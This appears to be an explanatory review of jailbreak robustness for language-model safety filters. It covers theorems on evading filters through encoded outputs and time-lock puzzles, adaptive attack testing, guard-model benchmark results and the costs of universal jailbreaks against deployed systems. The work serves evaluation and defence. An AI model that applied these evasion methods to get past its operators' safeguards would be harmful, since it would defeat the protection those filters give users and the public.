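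Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and outputs are finite. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a model can produce every finite string, a filter that makes no mistakes exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, so such a filter exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to build it.

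Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and that the user might know how to decode it. Any innocent-looking output could then be a forbidden text encoded in some such way. A filter that has to block everything a user might decode into a forbidden text would therefore have to block every output.

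This relies on a very demanding definition of a forbidden output. A code designed to turn a particular set of instructions into a particular poem may already contain those instructions, so the user would learn nothing from the poem. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would usually need a code that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. They also note that a user could combine harmless answers into something forbidden, which a filter that judges each answer alone cannot prevent.

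Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have much less computing time than the model they guard. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in sequence. Someone who knows them can take a shortcut, which saves an enormous amount of work when the numbers are large. With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 33$, the long way takes ten squarings and gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can reduce the exponent to 4 and get the same answer from $2^4$.

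A harmful request can be hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt behind a puzzle that takes time to solve. A model with enough time can recover the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some model and some source of harmful prompts defeat every filter that is much faster than the model.

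The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible. It also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks in cryptography. The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, but leaves open whether filters fail for the models people use.

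They prove two stronger versions in which the filter may use any polynomial amount of time, a standard definition of efficient computation. Both versions describe a hostile model, which cooperates with the attacker through a secret key. A further theorem covers output filters, even ones with more computing time than the model. It assumes that an answer's harmfulness depends on information hidden in a puzzle that the filter can't solve. This assumption could hold for a complex plan whose consequences are hard to foresee, but not for an answer that an expert would recognise as dangerous.

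The assumption that a filter needs less computation than the model is realistic, because operators generally use such filters. However, Ball and colleagues' theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Probes have that access, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a probe could recognise an encoded request once the model has decoded it.

Amer and colleagues come closest to answering these arguments. They show that even when a perfect filter is impossible, some filter can block every forbidden output while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of ordinary ones. It passes only outputs on a finite list, which is long enough to cover nearly all normal use. Nobody has a general method for compiling such a list. They also describe a case in which perfect enforcement is possible even for programs. If a monitor observes every action a program takes and can stop it, the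 monitor can block any action on a fixed list.

A low average error is a poor measure of how well a filter withstands attackers. Amer and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of uses are attacks, a share $\sigma$ of those succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one attack in every 1,000 uses and a 10% success rate, there is one harmful success in every 10,000 uses, however accurate the filter is on everything else.

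## How robustness is measured, and what current filters withstand

None of the published certificates protects a filter against free rewording, so operators of safety filters have to rely on tests. A test runs some attacks and counts the harmful inputs that get through. Let $E_i$ be the share of inputs on which attack $i$ succeeds, $E_{\text{any}}$ the share on which at least one attack succeeds, and $E_{\text{worst}}$ the share for which any successful alteration exists at all. Then:

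$$E_{\text{worst}} \ge E_{\text{any}} \ge \max_i E_i$$

A tester can measure only the two quantities on the right. If three attacks each succeed on 30% of the inputs, and no two succeed on the same input, the best single attack has a success rate of 30% even though 90% of the inputs can evade the filter. A low rate can mean that few evasive inputs exist or that the attacks missed many of them.

Nicholas Carlini, who had defeated defensive distillation with Wagner, gave an example in the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading security conference had published a defence for an image classifier that labelled 92% of unaltered pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack, accuracy on the pictures tested rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy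 fell to 5%.

A simple check would have caught this mistake: if the success rate falls when the attacker gets more time, queries or knowledge, the attack is faulty. An attacker can always ignore these extra resources, so they can't make evasion harder. Other tests have gone wrong in less obvious ways. Distillation hid the gradients that attacks relied on, and the PAD-SMA malware detector withstood attacks until testers designed one for it.

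### What an adaptive test involves

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to get past 12 published language-model defences, including stand-alone detectors, most of them more than 90% of the time. They argue that a convincing test must assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, because a design rarely stays secret for long.

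A robustness test also needs to give the attacker plenty of computing power. If a defence survives only because the tester stopped early, the result reflects how much computation the tester used rather than how robust the defence is. Some defences are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, as with encryption. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure in this sense if rented hardware could break it in a day.

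Their first lesson for evaluators is that testing against a small, fixed set of attacks gives misleading results. In most machine learning, a model that fits known cases too closely is still somewhat useful because future cases tend to resemble them, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases that don't. Developers also often train on the same public attacks they later use for testing.

Automated attacks are worth running, but surviving them is only a minimum requirement. Nasr and colleagues warn against designing a defence around any particular attack, since it may then stop only that one. Experiments of this kind cannot prove that a defence is robust, only show that testers tried hard to break it and failed.

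People still find attacks that automated searches miss. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so the two figures don't reflect equal effort, but the automated result alone would have overstated how robust the defences were. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand, tell outside testers exactly which defences are present, and publish the code where possible.

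Finally, the judge, usually another language model, can make mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score without being effective. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are harmful and the filter blocks 30 of them. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the filter will rate the other ten as harmless, so the test records no successful attacks instead of ten. Judges can also overcount successful attacks by including every answer that isn't a refusal. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

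### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Developers usually report how well a filter does on public collections of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%.

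Young suggests contamination as one explanation, meaning that the model's training data included the test prompts. A contaminated model can flag a prompt that was labelled harmful in its training data without having learned to flag others like it. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts state their harmful aims less openly than the public ones, and they reflect Young's expectations about which styles would succeed. With only 145 prompts, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

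The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which further complicates the comparison. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A filter that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points caused only by the mix of prompts.

For a fairer comparison, the last two columns of this table estimate the share of harmful prompts that each model caught, based on Young's totals. The estimates are ranges because Young does not report each model's results on the ten harmless new prompts.

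| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

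Qwen3Guard's fall reflects weaker detection, since it caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. Llama Guard 3 caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

This pattern is some evidence against the explanation that the new prompts were just harder for every filter, although a model that catches so little has less room to do worse. It fits contamination, but it also fits ordinary training on similar public jailbreaks, which would help a filter with familiar styles even if it had not been trained on the exact test prompts. Testing filters on new prompts written in the style of the public collections could separate these two explanations. A filter should do worse on the new versions if it had memorised the originals, but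 about as well if it had learned the style.

Young proposes judging filters mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts, but a filter that flagged prompts by tossing a coin would show no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points, yet it got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

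Young also found that smaller models were more accurate than larger ones from the same family, but about 65% of the test prompts were harmful, which favours a filter that flags a lot. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion version, but it wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with only 3% for the larger model. On real traffic, where nearly every prompt is harmless, the smaller model would have the lower accuracy.

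### Operating points

A classifier's operating point is the detection rate and false positive rate it has at a given threshold. Stokes and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.01% on Windows files, or 100 false alarms per million harmless files. Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of production queries, or 500 per million, and some of those flags were correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of those, 90 of the 500 flags would be correct and 410 would be false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.04%.

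A company can accept more false alarms if each one does less damage, so the right operating point depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm from an antivirus program can disable a computer. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, Anthropic passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a user with a harmless question still gets an answer.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic had tuned its safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries. If each session had 20 queries, and each query independently had a 0.26% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would contain a flag.

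Evasion rates at different thresholds can't be compared either. Suppose half of all malicious files score 2, the other half score 10, and an attack can lower any score by 3. With a threshold of 1, the detector catches every malicious file before the attack. After it, the first half score −1 and pass, so the evasion rate is 50%. With a threshold of 5, the detector catches only the files that score 10. It still catches them when the attack lowers their score to 7, so the evasion rate is 0%. Half of the malware gets through in both cases, but the detector with the higher threshold looks perfectly robust because it never caught the files that were easy to disguise.

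A fair comparison sets both classifiers to the same false positive rate on the same harmless inputs, then reports the share of all harmful inputs that get through under attack. The choice of harmless inputs also matters, because a filter that flags 0.1% of everyday conversations may flag a much larger share of the questions that biologists or security professionals ask.

Operators also change the thresholds of deployed filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, the cut may not have weakened protection much. But a test of the biology safeguards from June measured them at the earlier setting, so its result may no longer hold.

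### Filters on someone else's server

A malware author can often install a copy of the detector on a private computer and try as many variants as necessary. The genetic search by Xu, Qi and Evans ran for days on one desktop machine. Every attempt against a hosted safety filter passes through the operator's servers, where the operator can limit queries, log them and ban accounts.

These controls can matter more than the filter's accuracy. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

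$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 0.1% of succeeding, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. If the operator bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. An attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Real attackers also learn from each failure, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed.

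Logs let the operator find successful attacks and retrain the filter, but keeping them reduces users' privacy. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable must allow 30 days of data retention.

None of this protects a filter with public weights, such as Llama Guard, from an attacker who practises on a private copy. The attacker may then need only one query to evade the same filter on a company's servers.

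The controls also obstruct honest testers. Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update hosted systems without announcing it, so two teams that report different results may have tested different systems. They accept that layered and partly secret safeguards have protected users, but warn that secrecy can hide serious weaknesses from the people who would report them.

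Nasr and colleagues tested defences without query limits or bans because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to beat. Such a test measures the filter itself, and probably overstates what a casual attacker can achieve. Including limits and bans measures the whole service, but may understate what a patient attacker with many accounts can do.

### Old mistakes or ordinary security

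Researchers draw different lessons from the history of adversarial machine learning. Carlini presents it as a warning in his talk. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in about ten years, most of them on the narrow problem of small changes to images. Although they had an exact definition of success and a reliable search method, gradient descent, they kept publishing defences that failed, and the best results on a standard image benchmark had barely improved in the four years before the talk.

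Language-model safety has neither advantage, because harm has no formal definition and gradient descent doesn't work directly on tokens. Carlini therefore expected researchers to repeat the same mistakes, with less chance of discovering them. Rando and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their position paper, which they retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* in its 2026 version.

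*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern in the history of cybersecurity, where defenders patched one attack at a time while similar ones still worked. The paper is about training models to refuse, but two of its lessons also apply to filters. A defender can't stay ahead if a new attack takes much less effort than a new defence. Security that developers add to a finished system usually leaves gaps, which is a worry for filters because operators add them to existing models.

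Williams-King and colleagues favour designing systems so that whole classes of attack become impossible. Programmers spent decades trying to stop attacks that corrupt a program's memory, and the lasting solution was to use languages that prevent the errors those attacks exploit. Formal methods can also help where failure would be catastrophic. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to get the rate down to 0.01, which would leave about four bugs in the whole program instead of the 6,000 or more expected at the ordinary rate. The equivalent for a filter is unclear, because NASA's engineers can specify what their program should do, but nobody has an exact specification of a harmful request.

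When an audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because text allows far fewer possible inputs than an image with a million continuous values. Carlini was more worried about checking whether a defence works. For images, Carlini could tell within two days, but didn't think anyone could do this for a language model.

Rando and colleagues discuss another argument for optimism, that a safeguard only has to stop certain outputs, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. They reply that a dangerous answer can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking parts. Context also often matters for a filter, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question.

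Nasr and colleagues instead argue that testing language-model defences has more in common with ordinary computer security than with research on small changes to images. Security experts usually break systems by hand, tailoring the attack to the target and using automated tools to help. On this view, a weakness in one filter is to be expected, like a bug in a web browser. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

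Filters therefore need the institutions that software security already has. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. They want AI companies to adopt the kind of disclosure system that software companies built decades ago.

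The two sides overlap, since Carlini co-wrote both the pessimistic position paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*. They disagree mainly about what to aim for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, separates stopping a real adversary from measuring how far machines still fall short of people. Rando and colleagues similarly distinguish practical security from scientific understanding. For science, they recommend small, exactly defined problems, even if real attackers would ignore the limits. A company that runs a filter instead needs to know how much time, money and skill an attacker would need today.

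### Deployed systems in late 2026

Recent tests of deployed systems increasingly report how much effort an attack takes. They usually cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the filter. In December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers had jailbroken every frontier system they had examined, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models (Davies, 2025). Protection also varied by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

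Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering effort. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same automated attacks on four deployed systems, using several hundred thousand prompts. For example, if one candidate attack in 1,000 were universal and each cost 10 cents to test, finding one would cost about $100 on average.

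| System | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

This comparison is stronger evidence than separate reports from each developer, because all four systems faced the same attacks. The best and worst systems differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI concludes that the weaker systems could improve with defences that other companies already use. An attacker refused by one system can try another, so strong filters at two companies do little to stop someone with access to the others.

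The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for one set of tools. FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some systems, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor, not a certificate of security.

Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 were also encouraging. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreaks but did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be consistent with one about every 330 hours.

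Within weeks of Fable 5's launch, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic could fix a reported weakness quickly, but the figure covers only that technique and would stay the same even if a similar one evaded the classifier.

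Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after launch, and Anthropic's reply that it was not a real jailbreak. A company that counts only serious help with realistic attacks will report fewer failures than a critic who counts any forbidden answer, so readers need to know the criteria to interpret either count.

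In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

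Anthropic also reduces the disruption from false alarms by giving some users a different version of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Moving some legitimate specialists to Mythos lets Anthropic keep a stricter threshold on Fable, but part of the protection then depends on checking who the applicants are.
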